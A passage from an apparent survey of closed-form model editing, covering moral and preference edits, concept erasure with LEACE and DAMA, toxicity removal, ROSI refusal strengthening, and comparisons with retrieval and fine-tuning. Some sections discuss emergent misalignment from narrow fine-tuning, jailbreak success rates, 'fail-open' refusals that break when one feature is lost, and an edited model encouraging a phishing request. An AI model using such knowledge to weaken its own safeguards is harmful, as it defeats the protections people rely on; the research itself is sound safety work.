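Huang, Tan and colleagues claim that one edit can shift a model's "global moral alignment". They tested this by comparing the model's moral accuracy across many scenarios before and after a single edit. They report large shifts in both directions with ROME and FT-M, and smaller ones with prompting. Accuracy shifted most on scenarios about justice and virtue, and least on those about deontology.

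By the paper's own definition, these shifts are failures of locality. Its stated objective requires the edited model $f^*$ to match the original model $f$ on every input outside the edit,

$$f^*(x) = f(x) \quad \text{for all } x \notin \mathcal{X}_{\mathcal{E}},$$

where $\mathcal{X}_{\mathcal{E}}$ is the set of inputs that the edit is meant to affect. An edit that changes answers to hundreds of other scenarios violates this condition, even if all the new answers are better.

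The shift also need not be a change of values. The benchmark's judgement tests contain about as many right actions as wrong ones. Suppose a model judges 80% of them correctly, and an edit then makes it call every action acceptable. Its accuracy falls to about 50%, which looks like a serious moral decline even though the model has only become more likely to write one word. A score far below 50% would be better evidence of changed values, because the model would have to distinguish right from wrong to reverse them so consistently. For beneficial edits, the best evidence would be a rise from a score that was already well above 50%.

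A preference for one answer would also help reconcile the two studies. In *CounterMoral*, ROME's edits usually failed to carry over to a rewording of the same action, so it would be strange if their meaning had spread to unrelated actions. But *CounterMoral* required a particular word, such as "creativity", to outrank every other word, while a judgement test offers a choice between a few words that all the questions share. If a model gives one verdict a probability of 55% and the other 45%, a shift of just over 0.2 in the log-odds reverses its answer. Even small overlaps between keys could cause such a shift on many questions at once.

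A control edit could test this explanation by attaching the same verdict to something with no moral content, such as a badly cooked meal. If moral accuracy changed just as much, the original edit's moral content could not have caused the change.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) had already reported a similar spread in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*. After ROME wrote one sentence expressing a gender stereotype into Llama 3 8B, the model's bias score rose not only for questions about gender but also for those about race, religion and sexual orientation. Chen and colleagues call this catastrophic for fairness. However, their score counts answers such as "unknown" as unbiased and any answer that picks out a person or group as biased. An edit that made the model more willing to guess would therefore raise the score in every category, even if the prejudice did not spread. That would be a different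 kind of harm.

Narrow training can change a model's behaviour broadly, so an edit could cause a real shift in values. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes models that give harmful answers on unrelated topics after fine-tuning on insecure code. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, blocking a small set of directions in the activations during narrow fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Those directions existed before the fine-tuning, so a ROME edit whose residual pointed partly along them might also cause broad misalignment, but the experiment didn't test closed-form edits.

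Fine-tuning on a single false claim can also make a model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on 12 false claims about recent events, one at a time. All the resulting models learned to assert the false claim, but a probe of their activations still favoured the true one to varying degrees. The more strongly the probe favoured the true claim, the more often the model gave misaligned answers, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. Misalignment was lower for 11 of the 12 claims when the training data described a coherent world in which the false claim was true.

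ROME and MEMIT seem to suppress old facts without overwriting them. *One Mask to Rule Them All* traces this to excessive attention in the edited models. A moral edit that works this way would change the model's verdict but leave the original judgement in place. That could be a problem, because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues link a similar inconsistency to misalignment. But they trained on whole datasets of false answers, so their result may not carry over to a single matrix update.

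On current evidence, the broad shifts look more like an uncontrolled side effect than a precise change of values. Even if some of them reflect changed values, the editor specified only one response to one scenario. The effect on other scenarios depends on the overlap between keys and on the later layers, neither of which the editor chose on moral grounds.

Ordinary capability tests would miss both kinds of change. In Llama 3 8B, none of four general scores moved by more than 1.2 percentage points after ROME's ethical or harmful edits. (The 99.6% score for GSM8K, a set of maths problems, is implausibly high. A later paper by the same lead author gives 62.0% for GSM8K and 99.4% for BoolQ, almost the reverse of the figures here, so the labels are probably swapped in one of the papers. The scores are stable either way.) A moral benchmark would detect a broad moral shift but might miss a harmful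 edit that stayed within its intended scope. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that more precise editing methods make undetected attacks more likely.

### Preferences, opinions and professional judgement

*Trends in Integration of Knowledge and Large Language Models* (2023) describes PersonalityEdit, an early benchmark for editing the personality that a model shows in its opinions on chosen topics. Huang, Cui and colleagues used editing to give a model a user's preferences. The subject of each edit was a category such as "hobby", and the object was a preference such as "cycling".

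ROME did well on direct questions such as "What's my hobby?" but failed to generalise to rewordings, requests for product recommendations and indirect questions such as what to do at the weekend. An indirect question need not contain the word "hobby", so the edited key may never occur. Using several synonyms for each subject and object improved the results on reworded and indirect questions, and most of the gain came from the first three. The synonyms allow more phrases to trigger the edit, but someone still has to supply them. Edited preferences lasted through ten turns of unrelated conversation, while a preference stated only in the prompt had mostly lost its effect by the eighth.

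Survey opinions provide a better test of whether edits carry over to a person's wider views. *PersonaEdit* (Huang, Chen and Yen, 2026) uses 30 people's answers to American opinion surveys, written as triples of subject, relation and object. In one triple, the subject is "victim of a terrorist attack", the relation is the rest of a question about how much the person worries, and the object is "Worry a little". Unedited Llama 3.1 8B matched 39.7% of a person's answers. MEMIT and AlphaEdit raised this to about 90% on the edited questions and about 65% on reworded ones.

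ROME's score stayed at 39.3%. This is odd, because ROME's formula fits each target exactly at the time of the edit, and the model showed little sign of damage. A fault in the set-up seems more likely than ROME being unable to edit opinions.

Huang, Chen and Yen made 120 edits for each of ten people, all on one topic, and then tested other questions to see how far the opinions spread.

| Questions | Average change in accuracy | People with better / worse / unchanged results |
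|---|---|---|
| Edited | +49.6 points | 10 / 0 / 0 |
| Same topic, not edited | +1.6 points | 3 / 4 / 3 |
| Other topics | +3.5 points | 9 / 1 / 0 |

After the edits, other questions on the same topic improved less on average than questions on other topics, and the change for individual people ranged from −11.8 to +22.6 points. This suggests that the edits did not change how the model represents a person's views, since that should have improved same-topic questions most. The small but consistent gain on other topics could come from learning how the person tends to answer surveys, such as preferring moderate options, or from learning to reply with one of the listed options.

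With 200 edits per person drawn from many topics, accuracy on new questions rose from 33.4% to 44.7%. Putting the person's demographic details and three similar past answers in the prompt gave almost the same accuracy, 44.6%, without changing any weights. Combining the two methods raised accuracy to 47.0%, so the edits added some information beyond what was in the prompt.

Professional judgement proved harder to write into a model as a set of rules. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEdit to try to make Llama 3.1 8B score business proposals as each of nine experts had. Exact matches with the experts' scores rose from 17.9% to 27.9%. AlphaEdit beat LoRA for five of the experts, but always by less than five points, while LoRA's largest lead was over 25 points.

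Adding an expert's own scoring criteria to the edit lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts and raised it for only one. The experts wrote these criteria after scoring the proposals, so the criteria may not describe how they decided. The gains from editing could also come from changing the model's usual score, without teaching it anything about how an expert judges a proposal. For one expert, the unedited model matched only 2.3% of the scores, which suggests that it consistently scored too high or too low, and a change to its usual score could correct much of that error.

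## Editing a general trait through one direction in the weights

Some changes should affect a model's response to almost any input. Someone who wants a model to stop producing toxic language, for example, can't list every prompt that might provoke it. A second family of closed-form edits suits such cases better because these edits add or remove one component of a layer's output for all keys, whereas ROME and MEMIT attach a new value to a particular key.

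### Key edits and direction edits

A rank-one change to a weight matrix has the form $ab^T$, so it adds $a\,(b^Tx)$ to the output for input $x$. The edit always adds a multiple of $a$, and $b$ determines the multiple for each input. In ROME, $a$ is the residual and $b$ comes from the edited key.

A direction edit starts from a direction $u$ of length one in the layer's output. Removing it gives

$$W' = (I - uu^T)W, \qquad W'x = Wx - u\,(u^TWx).$$

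This is also a rank-one change, but $b$ is now $-W^Tu$, which depends on the original matrix and not on any key. For every input, the edit removes the component of the matrix's output along $u$.

Suppose the first entry of a layer's output is positive when the next pronoun is likely to be "she" and negative when it is likely to be "he". The layer returns $(3, 1)$ for a prompt about a nurse and $(-2, 4)$ for one about a mechanic. Removing the first direction sets this entry to zero for every profession, including those the editor never considered, so the two outputs become $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 4)$. A key edit that changes the nurse's output to $(0, 1)$ has the residual $(-3, 0)$. If the mechanic's key receives a tenth of that residual, the mechanic's output becomes $(-2.3, 4)$, which slightly strengthens that stereotype.

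### Erasing a concept with LEACE

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for removing a concept from a network's internal vectors while changing them as little as possible. The method requires labels for the concept, such as whether each text describes a man or a woman. Afterwards, no linear classifier (one that predicts the label from a weighted sum of the vector's entries) can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess.

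This condition, that no linear classifier beats a constant guess, holds exactly when all the groups have the same mean vector. The usual losses are convex, so a classifier's average loss over a group is at least the loss at its average prediction for that group. For a linear classifier, that average prediction depends only on the group's mean. If all the means are equal, the average predictions are equal too, so a constant guess does at least as well. If the means differ, a small weight along the difference lowers the standard cross-entropy loss below that of the best constant guess.

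For two groups, let $\delta$ be the difference between their means, $\mu$ the overall mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the vectors. LEACE subtracts $Q(x - \mu)$ from each vector $x$. To make the group means equal, $Q$ has to remove all of $\delta$, so the problem is

$$\min_Q\ \mathrm{tr}(Q\Sigma Q^T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q\delta = \delta.$$

This is ROME's constrained least-squares problem, with $\delta$ as both key and residual and $\Sigma$ in place of $C$. The solution therefore has the same form:

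$$x' = x - \delta\,\frac{\delta^T\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^T\Sigma^{-1}\delta}.$$

The general version described by Belrose and colleagues rescales the vectors so that all directions vary equally, projects to find the part that correlates with the labels, and undoes the rescaling before subtracting that part. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a concept with two values takes up at most one direction. A concept with $n$ values can take up as many as $n - 1$.

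Because LEACE accounts for the covariance, it changes the vectors much less than an orthogonal projection does. If $\Sigma$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, $\mu$ is zero and $\delta = (1, 1)$, LEACE moves the point $(10, 0)$ to about $(9.9, -0.1)$. An orthogonal projection moves it to $(5, -5)$, and its mean squared change over all the vectors is about 25 times as large. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase information about parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B, which raised the model's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. SAL, a similar method that doesn't adjust for correlations between features, raised it to 3.24. Removing random directions had no effect.

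### What remains after a linear erasure

Groups with equal means can still have different distributions. If one group's vectors all lie at 0 along some direction and the other's lie at $-1$ and $+1$ equally often, the means are equal, but squaring the value separates the groups perfectly. A network's later layers are nonlinear, so they could use this difference. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that removing every nonlinear trace of group membership without damaging the vectors is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

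Even a linear score can remain informative because, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes, equal means do not rule out differences in ranking. Suppose one group always scores 0, while the other scores $+1$ nine times out of ten and $-9$ otherwise. Both average zero, yet a random member of the second group scores higher than a member of the first 90% of the time.

Two groups can also have equal means over a whole population but differ within parts of it. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the vectors that BERT, an older language model, produced for short biographies, and used a classifier to predict each person's profession from them. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the classifier on the erased vectors, the gap rose to 0.158. This is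 probably because male and female nurses, for example, can still have different mean vectors when the means for all men and all women are equal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes between erasing a concept overall and erasing it within each category of the task.

### Gender bias in language models

Multiplying an erasure into the matrix that produces the vectors turns the erasure into a weight edit. If $P$ removes a concept from $Wx$, replacing $W$ with $PW$ removes it for every $x$ without adding parts to the model.

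*Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2023) used this approach to reduce gender stereotypes. Its method, DAMA, starts with prompts that mention a profession and invite a pronoun, such as "The salesperson laughed because". It uses gradient descent to find the output vectors that would make the model write "he", "she" or "they". It then uses partial least squares to identify the output directions most closely related to these vectors, and projects those directions out of the second feed-forward matrix. In LLaMA 7B, DAMA removed 256 directions from each of nine layers, so "one direction" is a simplification for a concept this broad.

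To measure bias, Limisiewicz and colleagues subtracted the probability of "she" from that of "he" and fitted the difference to two human ratings of each profession, one for stereotype and one for the word's factual gender. Factual gender is strong for "king" and absent for "lifeguard". A stereotype coefficient of 0.235 means that a fully male stereotype raises the difference by 23.5 percentage points. The table shows results for professions left out of the editing.

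| LLaMA 7B | Stereotype coefficient | Factual-gender coefficient | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.235 | 0.320 | 26.1 |
| MEMIT | 0.209 | 0.282 | 26.1 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.144 | 0.261 | 51.1 |
| DAMA | −0.005 | 0.038 | 28.9 |

MEMIT, used to attach a random pronoun to each profession in the training set, hardly changed the bias for new professions. DAMA removed the bias almost completely but also removed nearly all the factual gender information, so the edited model would assign a much lower probability to "he" for a king. Larger models kept more of both the bias and the factual information. In the 65-billion-parameter version, the stereotype coefficient fell only from 0.249 to 0.185, while accuracy on an easy science test fell from 73.9% to 67.7%.

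Bias also fell much less on other tests. On WinoBias, where the model must identify which person a pronoun refers to, the accuracy gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences fell from 40.3 to 31.5 points in LLaMA 7B. The directions that control a pronoun after a short prompt evidently account for only part of the gender stereotypes a model has learned.

*Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) replaced partial least squares with LEACE, which determines the number of directions automatically. That number was between 304 and 782 per layer in a 13-billion-parameter model, because the label is a vector of pronoun information rather than a choice between two groups. The new method, 2DAMA, also spares directions that mainly carry factual gender, but there were at most 22 of these per layer. The edit removed about 99% of the covariance with stereotypes but also 54%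 to 69% of the covariance with factual gender.

Sparing those directions preserved more of the factual signal but also more of the stereotype signal, because a projection can't fully separate two signals that share the same directions. In Llama 3 8B, it raised the factual coefficient from 0.157 to 0.209 compared with plain LEACE, and raised the stereotype coefficient by almost the same amount, from 0.084 to 0.140. The tradeoff was better in Llama 2 13B, where the factual coefficient rose by 0.047 and the stereotype coefficient by 0.021.

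### Toxic language

*Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) describes ProFS, a method for removing toxicity using pairs of texts, one toxic and one not. ProFS subtracts the model's internal vector for the non-toxic text in each pair from its vector for the toxic one. It then uses singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of the differences, and projects these out of the second feed-forward matrices in the upper layers. GPT-2 medium needed two directions, and the words most closely associated with each were mostly swear words.

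With 500 pairs of texts, ProFS lowered GPT-2 medium's toxicity score on provocative prompts from 48.0% to 26.8%, while perplexity rose from 29.7 to 32.5. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one text of each pair, lowered the score to 37.6% with the same amount of data. ProFS took 16 seconds, compared with 187 seconds for DPO. Even with 50 pairs, ProFS lowered the score to 30.6%.

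The results depend heavily on which directions and layers are edited. Before the decomposition, ProFS removes the average vector of the harmless texts from the differences, because that vector encodes common words such as "the" and "and". Without this step, toxicity fell to 9.9%, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense. LEACE avoids this problem by subtracting the mean before erasing. Editing layers 1 to 10 instead of the upper ones raised toxicity to 74.6%.

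ProFS also worked almost as well when Uppaal and colleagues swapped the labels in half of the pairs, while DPO did worse with the swapped labels than no training at all. The ProFS decomposition depends only on $\sum_i t_it_i^T$, where $t_i$ is the difference for pair $i$. Swapping a pair's labels reverses the sign of $t_i$, which leaves this sum unchanged. This is useful when labels are unreliable, but it also means that the method removes what differs between the texts in a pair largely regardless of which text people prefer.

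A high win rate on broader preferences doesn't establish that an edit gave the model better values. After an edit with 500 pairs covering many kinds of preference, a language model judge preferred the edited Mistral 7B's answers to the original's 78.2% of the time, compared with 74.1% for DPO. But in one answer published as an example of improvement, the edited model told a user who wanted to build a phishing site that it couldn't be done, then that the user would probably succeed.

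### Concepts in image models

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, combined the two approaches. Their method, UCE, edits the matrices through which a text prompt guides an image generator. It minimises

$$\sum_{i \in E}\lVert Wc_i - v_i^*\rVert^2 + \sum_{j \in P}\lVert Wc_j - W_{old}c_j\rVert^2,$$

where $c$ is the vector for a piece of text, $E$ contains the concepts to edit and $P$ those to preserve. This is MEMIT's objective with a chosen list of preserved keys, so UCE is a key edit in form. But it builds its targets from directions and doesn't need gradient descent to find them. To balance the gender of doctors, it sets

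$$v^* = W_{old}(c + \alpha_1a_1 + \alpha_2a_2),$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the vectors for "male" and "female". To erase an artist's style, it uses the old output for a general word such as "art".

Solving for the weights takes less than a minute, but finding the right $\alpha$ takes longer. Gandikota and colleagues generated images after each edit, measured the ratio of men to women and adjusted $\alpha$. Once a profession was balanced, they added it to the preserved list, because changing one profession could disturb another. Over 35 professions, the average deviation from an even split fell from 0.67 to 0.22, which corresponds to a split of roughly 5:1 before editing and 3:2 after.

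UCE erased 100 artists with little loss of image quality. When it erased 500, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images rose from the original model's 14.5 to 72.4, even though the objective explicitly preserved the remaining artists. Debiasing also failed to cover combinations of words. The model generated equal numbers of men and women for "person", but 88% of its images of a "successful person" were of men. Someone has to find and edit such phrases, much as they would with facts.

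*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) uses UCE as a baseline and notes that closed-form methods vary in how well they isolate a concept from unrelated features. *Empty SPACE* (2026) builds on UCE's objective but changes only some of the weights, in several rounds.

### Strengthening refusals

A direction edit can also add to a trait. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, introduced Rank-One Safety Injection (ROSI) in August 2025 to make chat models refuse harmful requests more reliably. They ran 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests through a model and subtracted the average internal vector for the harmless ones from the average for the harmful ones. They chose the layer whose direction most increased refusals of harmful requests while hardly changing predictions on harmless ones. With $s$ as this direction, scaled to length one,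 ROSI changes every matrix that writes to the residual stream:

$$W' = W + \alpha\, s\, \bar w^T.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength and $\bar w$ is the average of the rows of $W$. The product $\bar w^Tx$ equals the average of the entries of $Wx$, so the push towards refusal varies between inputs and reverses when that average is negative. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee the small, consistent push that Abu Shairah and colleagues describe, and nothing in $\bar w$ distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

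The edit can still affect harmless and harmful requests differently if the model already separates them. Suppose the model refuses when the component along $s$ exceeds 1. If a harmless request produces 0.1 and a disguised harmful one produces 0.8, adding 0.3 to both makes the model refuse only the harmful one.

The table shows results for six of the nine chat models tested. The researchers measured refusals on 550 harmful instructions and compliance on 512 ordinary ones.

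| Model | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 81.3% → 99.5% | 99.6% → 97.7% | 61.6% → 61.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79.5% → 92.7% | 99.2% → 95.9% | 46.0% → 45.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% → 99.1% | 99.6% → 99.6% | 68.0% → 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 90.4% → 99.3% | 98.6% → 91.4% | 45.8% → 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.8% → 100% | 100% → 99.0% | 71.8% → 71.9% |
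| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.9% → 100% | 100% → 99.4% | 78.8% → 78.9% |

The strongest result is that the models largely kept their abilities. No model's MMLU score changed by more than 0.6 points, and the largest drop on any of six ability tests was 4.4 points, on BoolQ with the smallest model. That model also lost the most compliance, perhaps because it separates harmful from harmless requests less clearly. The compliance figures probably understate the loss, since ordinary instructions rarely sound dangerous. The harmless requests in XSTest would be a harder test because they resemble dangerous ones.

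ROSI also made models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. On one set of jailbreaks, the edit reduced Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful answers from 90.7% to 36.7%. More than a third of the attacks still worked, and Abu Shairah and colleagues recommend using ROSI alongside other defences.

The effect carried over between languages better than most fact edits do. Editing with a direction computed from English prompts raised Yi-6B-Chat's refusal rate for Arabic requests from 34.6% to 77.8%. The model evidently represents harmful requests in both languages partly along the same direction.

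### Why some traits respond to one direction

Edits to moral judgements generalised poorly in *CounterMoral* because a new description of the same action has a different key. A direction edit avoids this problem because it applies to all keys. DAMA's comparison with MEMIT is the most direct evidence that this difference matters, but it doesn't isolate the cause, because the reported scores cover only unseen professions and don't show whether MEMIT's edits worked on the professions it was given.

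Researchers find the direction by averaging over many requests, which probably helps as well because it cancels much of what is specific to each topic and keeps what the harmful requests have in common. A fact edit takes its target vector from a single statement, and the search for that vector does not separate its general part from the rest.

But the traits also differ. To change how often a model refuses, swears or chooses "he" over "she", an edit has to make a small set of outputs more or less likely, and the desired shift is much the same in most contexts. A moral view involves opposite verdicts on cheating in an exam and helping a classmate, and a direction that favours approval would push both verdicts the same way. It could make a model more lenient or more severe overall, but it couldn't make the model accept cheating while still condemning theft, unless the model already had a direction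 for that distinction. The success of ROSI is therefore weak evidence that direction edits could give a model a new moral view.

### Where direction edits fail

All these methods need a direction that already represents the trait. Abu Shairah and colleagues tried ROSI on four Dolphin models, which their developers had trained not to refuse. Computing the direction in the usual way lowered the refusal rate in three of them, including the Dolphin version of Qwen2.5-3B, where it fell from 50.0% to 33.6%. That model's internal vectors for harmful and harmless requests overlapped, so the difference between their averages was not a reliable direction for refusal. The researchers then computed the direction with a system prompt that told the model to refuse unsafe requests. This direction raised the refusal rate to 86.0%, even with the prompt removed.

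Another result from Abu Shairah and colleagues makes it less clear how much the exact direction matters. The direction from Qwen2.5-32B worked better in Qwen2.5-14B than the smaller model's own direction. They suggest that the larger model may have learned a better representation of safety. But there is no obvious reason why two separately trained networks would use the same internal coordinates, even if their vectors have the same length. The Dolphin results show that not every direction works, but a comparison with random directions would show how much of the gain is specific to safety.

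A direction edit also affects two contexts differently only if the model already represents them differently. DAMA weakened the link between "king" and "he" because the model used the same directions for facts and stereotypes. ROSI pushes the model towards refusing both a chemistry student and a poisoner if it represents their questions similarly. The loss is not always severe, though. After ProFS removed toxic directions from Mistral 7B, the model could still explain the origin of a swear word.

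Edits of this general kind can also weaken a model's safeguards. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that the weakness lies in how current models refuse. Refusal involves several internal features, but losing one is often enough to make the model comply, so they call it "fail-open". They trained models to refuse through several independent directions, so that the others still work if one fails. Across six kinds of jailbreak, attacks on these models succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, and the models still answered 88.5% of benign prompts.

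ROSI strengthens a direction that the model already relies on, so it can raise the refusal rate without creating a backup direction. Adding a second direction to the weights would probably not be enough either, because the rest of the network would have to turn it into refusals. Coalson and Hong used repeated rounds of training to produce that effect.

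## Comparison with retrieval and fine-tuning, and survival of later training

Retrieval and continual fine-tuning are alternatives to closed-form edits for keeping a model's facts up to date. Retrieval stores the new facts as text, finds the ones closest to each question and adds them to the prompt, leaving the weights unchanged. Continual fine-tuning trains the model on each new set of facts as it arrives. A fair comparison would give all three methods the same facts and test them with the same questions.

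### Half a million changes from Wikidata

Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, made this comparison on a much larger scale than earlier editing tests. They compared snapshots of the Wikidata database from February to July 2024 and turned the new and changed entries into 506,035 question-answer pairs, a benchmark called WikiBigEdit. The five models they studied, each with seven or eight billion parameters, answered about 82% of the questions incorrectly before any update. Unlike CounterFact, WikiBigEdit uses real facts, though some are old facts newly added to Wikidata, such as who supervised Omar Khayyám's studies.

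With Llama 2, the accuracy of ROME, R-ROME and MEMIT fell rapidly within the first few hundred updates, and the model collapsed. WISE, which stores edits in added modules, avoided collapse, but within 10,000 updates its accuracy had fallen back to its starting level.

Thede and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit or batch-equivalent editing, which last much longer. But no closed-form method could easily handle the whole benchmark. The benchmark has about 35 facts for every input to the edited matrix in Llama 3, so a single batch would give each fact, on average, at most 3% of its own residual. Spreading the edits over five layers would raise that limit, but five such matrices together still have only 71,680 inputs.

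Retrieval did best. It answered the original questions almost perfectly throughout, but this was an easy test because the store contained those exact questions. Its scores of 78.6% on reworded questions and 66.2% on questions written in the style of a character, such as a pirate, are better evidence. On both of these question types, accuracy for older facts declined as the store filled up.

Answers to questions that combined two facts barely improved. For example, "Who makes the product that podcasts are named after?" requires the facts that podcasts are named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod, but the question doesn't mention the iPod. The lookup found both facts in only about 10% of cases, and even then the models had difficulty combining them. Weight edits also work poorly for such questions.

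Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) also beat the specialised editors, but the model gradually lost earlier facts and eventually did no better than the original. Blending the adapter weights after each time interval, a form of model merging, largely prevented this. The merged model learned more slowly at first but overtook plain LoRA after about 100,000 updates. Part of fine-tuning's advantage may come from making ten passes over all the facts from an interval together, at least 26,790 at a time, whereas ROME has to write each fact separately.

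### Retrieval against nine parameter-based methods

Ren and colleagues, who also proposed the theory of large relative changes in weak directions, compared nine methods that change or add parameters with SCR (Selective Contextual Reasoning), a simple retrieval system. They tested six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, one of them trained to reason at length before answering. The facts came from ZsRE, from false statements based on Wikidata, and from ELKEN, a dataset of events that each involve several connected facts. The models answered in free text, and another language model judged the answers. Its judgements agreed with human ones on 96% of 250 sampled answers.

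The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after a full sequence of ZsRE edits. The last column covers questions about consequences of the new facts, including reversed questions and questions that use another name for the same thing.

| Method | Edited questions | Reworded questions | Unrelated questions | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.7% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 3.7% |
| ROME | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
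| MEMIT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5% | 55.5% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| SCR | 84.4% | 75.6% | 16.0% | 46.4% |

ROME's success rate on the edited questions was 80% after one edit, 43% after 20 and 2% after 50. MEMIT still scored 71% after 500 edits but had fallen to zero by 1,000.

SCR had the highest average score in every condition, even after a single edit, but not the highest score on every measure. After single edits to Qwen3-14B, ROME answered 68.5% of the edited questions correctly and SCR only 49.3%. SCR's higher average came mainly from its score on consequences, which was 34.7% compared with ROME's 5.5%.

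Retrieval can also affect unrelated answers, because the lookup may add irrelevant facts to the prompt. After the full sequence, 46.0% of SCR's answers to unrelated questions exactly matched the original model's, compared with 1.3% of AlphaEdit's.

The comparison may understate what AlphaEdit can do. In a separate check on Llama 3.1, increasing the penalty on the size of its updates from 1 to 10 raised its success rate from 37.2% to 66.7%. Ren and colleagues tried no higher value in that check, so a stronger penalty might have worked even better. But AlphaEdit failed completely on long sequences in Llama 2 and Mistral with both settings, so it may need careful tuning for each model.

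### Events and reasoning

The event tests put editing at a further disadvantage because GPT-4o split each event into triples for the parameter-based methods, while SCR received the original text. After the full sequence of edits to Llama 3.1, SCR answered 53.0% of questions about the events correctly, compared with 14.2% for AlphaEdit and 7.1% for the unedited model. As in the comparison by Slocum and colleagues, the result reflects the triple format as well as the update formula, but these editors require that format.

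The paper's reasoning results only partly support its conclusion that parameter-based editing consistently harms core abilities. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, averaged 53.5% on five mathematics benchmarks before editing. With ROME, its average fell to 50.7% after 10 edits and to zero after 100. With AlphaEdit, it still averaged 53.1% after 100 edits, and its average on three broader tests fell only from 54.2% to 52.9%.

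The edited facts themselves survived reasoning less well. AlphaEdit's success rate on this model was 46% after sequential editing. In one case, an edit made Dagobert the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. The model began its reasoning with "Dagobert", then questioned that answer and gave Clovis I, a Frankish king. An edit that controls the first few words of an answer can evidently lose its effect when the model reasons at length before answering. Models trained on synthetic documents rarely reversed their answers in this way.

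### The case for changing the weights

Retrieval needs a store of facts and a lookup for every question, and it makes the prompt longer. With 1,000 stored facts, Llama 3.1 took 1.75 seconds per question using the retrieval method SCR, compared with 0.83 seconds after editing with AlphaEdit. Thede and colleagues found a similar slowdown, with response time at most doubling after half a million updates. A developer who publishes a model's weights also can't ensure that other people run the model with the store.

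Retrieval leaves the old fact in the weights, so the model can still give the old answer when the lookup fails. ROME and MEMIT also seem to suppress old facts rather than erase them, which weakens this argument for preferring closed-form editing.

An edit's remaining advantages over retrieval are that it comes with the weights and adds no delay, but fine-tuning shares both. Editing seems to add little when retrieval is available. With 1,000 facts, SCR alone averaged 56.3% over the four measures, compared with 51.2% when combined with AlphaEdit. On consequences, the combination scored only 29.5%, compared with 46.3% for SCR alone.

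### Fine-tuning with an ordinary schedule

Editing papers have usually presented fine-tuning as a weak baseline, but *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) traced much of that weakness to an unusual training schedule. The standard editing code trained the model on one fact until it was learned and never returned to it, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Ordinary fine-tuning revisits every fact by passing over the whole dataset several times.

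They first changed only this schedule. With FT-M, an existing fine-tuning method, the share of 1,000 ZsRE edits that succeeded rose from 75.3% to 99.7% in Llama 3, from 41.1% to 100% in Mistral and from 58.7% to 99.8% in Qwen2.5. In Llama 3, success on reworded questions rose from 67.2% to 91.8%. General ability still suffered, but averaging gradients over several facts at each step, as ordinary training does, preserved much more of it.

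Yang, Tang and colleagues then tried training Llama 3 in 160 different places, five choices of component in each of its 32 layers. The model could learn the new facts in nearly all of these places, much as ROME's edits succeed at most layers. The choice of place had more effect on how well the model handled rewordings and kept its general ability. The best compromise was the second feed-forward matrix in layer 22, well above the layers that MEMIT and AlphaEdit edit.

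The resulting method, LocFT-BF, had an average success rate 33.72% higher than the best existing editors on long sequences. It also handled 100,000 edits, and a model with 72 billion parameters, without reducing general ability.

This result overturns the claim that fine-tuning can't make many edits, but it doesn't show that gradient descent is inherently better than a closed-form solution. LocFT-BF trains repeatedly on earlier facts, so a developer has to save them and train again when new ones arrive. Batch-equivalent editing also accounts for all earlier facts, through its stored sums, so comparing the two would be fairer. The three measures used to develop LocFT-BF leave out neighbouring subjects, on which plain fine-tuning did worst in the original MEMIT experiments.

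### What an edit costs

A closed-form edit uses compute to estimate the key covariance $C$, search for the target vectors and solve for the new weights.

Estimating $C$ can take many hours, but it is needed only once per layer of a model. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) reduces this to a few minutes by using only ten times the theoretical minimum number of tokens. If that minimum is the number of entries in a key, Llama 3 would require about 143,000 tokens. The paper tested single edits and batches but not sequences, and it did not measure how the smaller sample affects general ability. Storing $C$ for one layer of Llama 3 takes about 0.8 gigabytes in single precision.

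Each fact requires its own search for a target vector, which takes time. MEMIT's 10,000 edits to GPT-J took 2.7 seconds each on average. Ren and colleagues measured 14 seconds per edit for AlphaEdit on a newer model.

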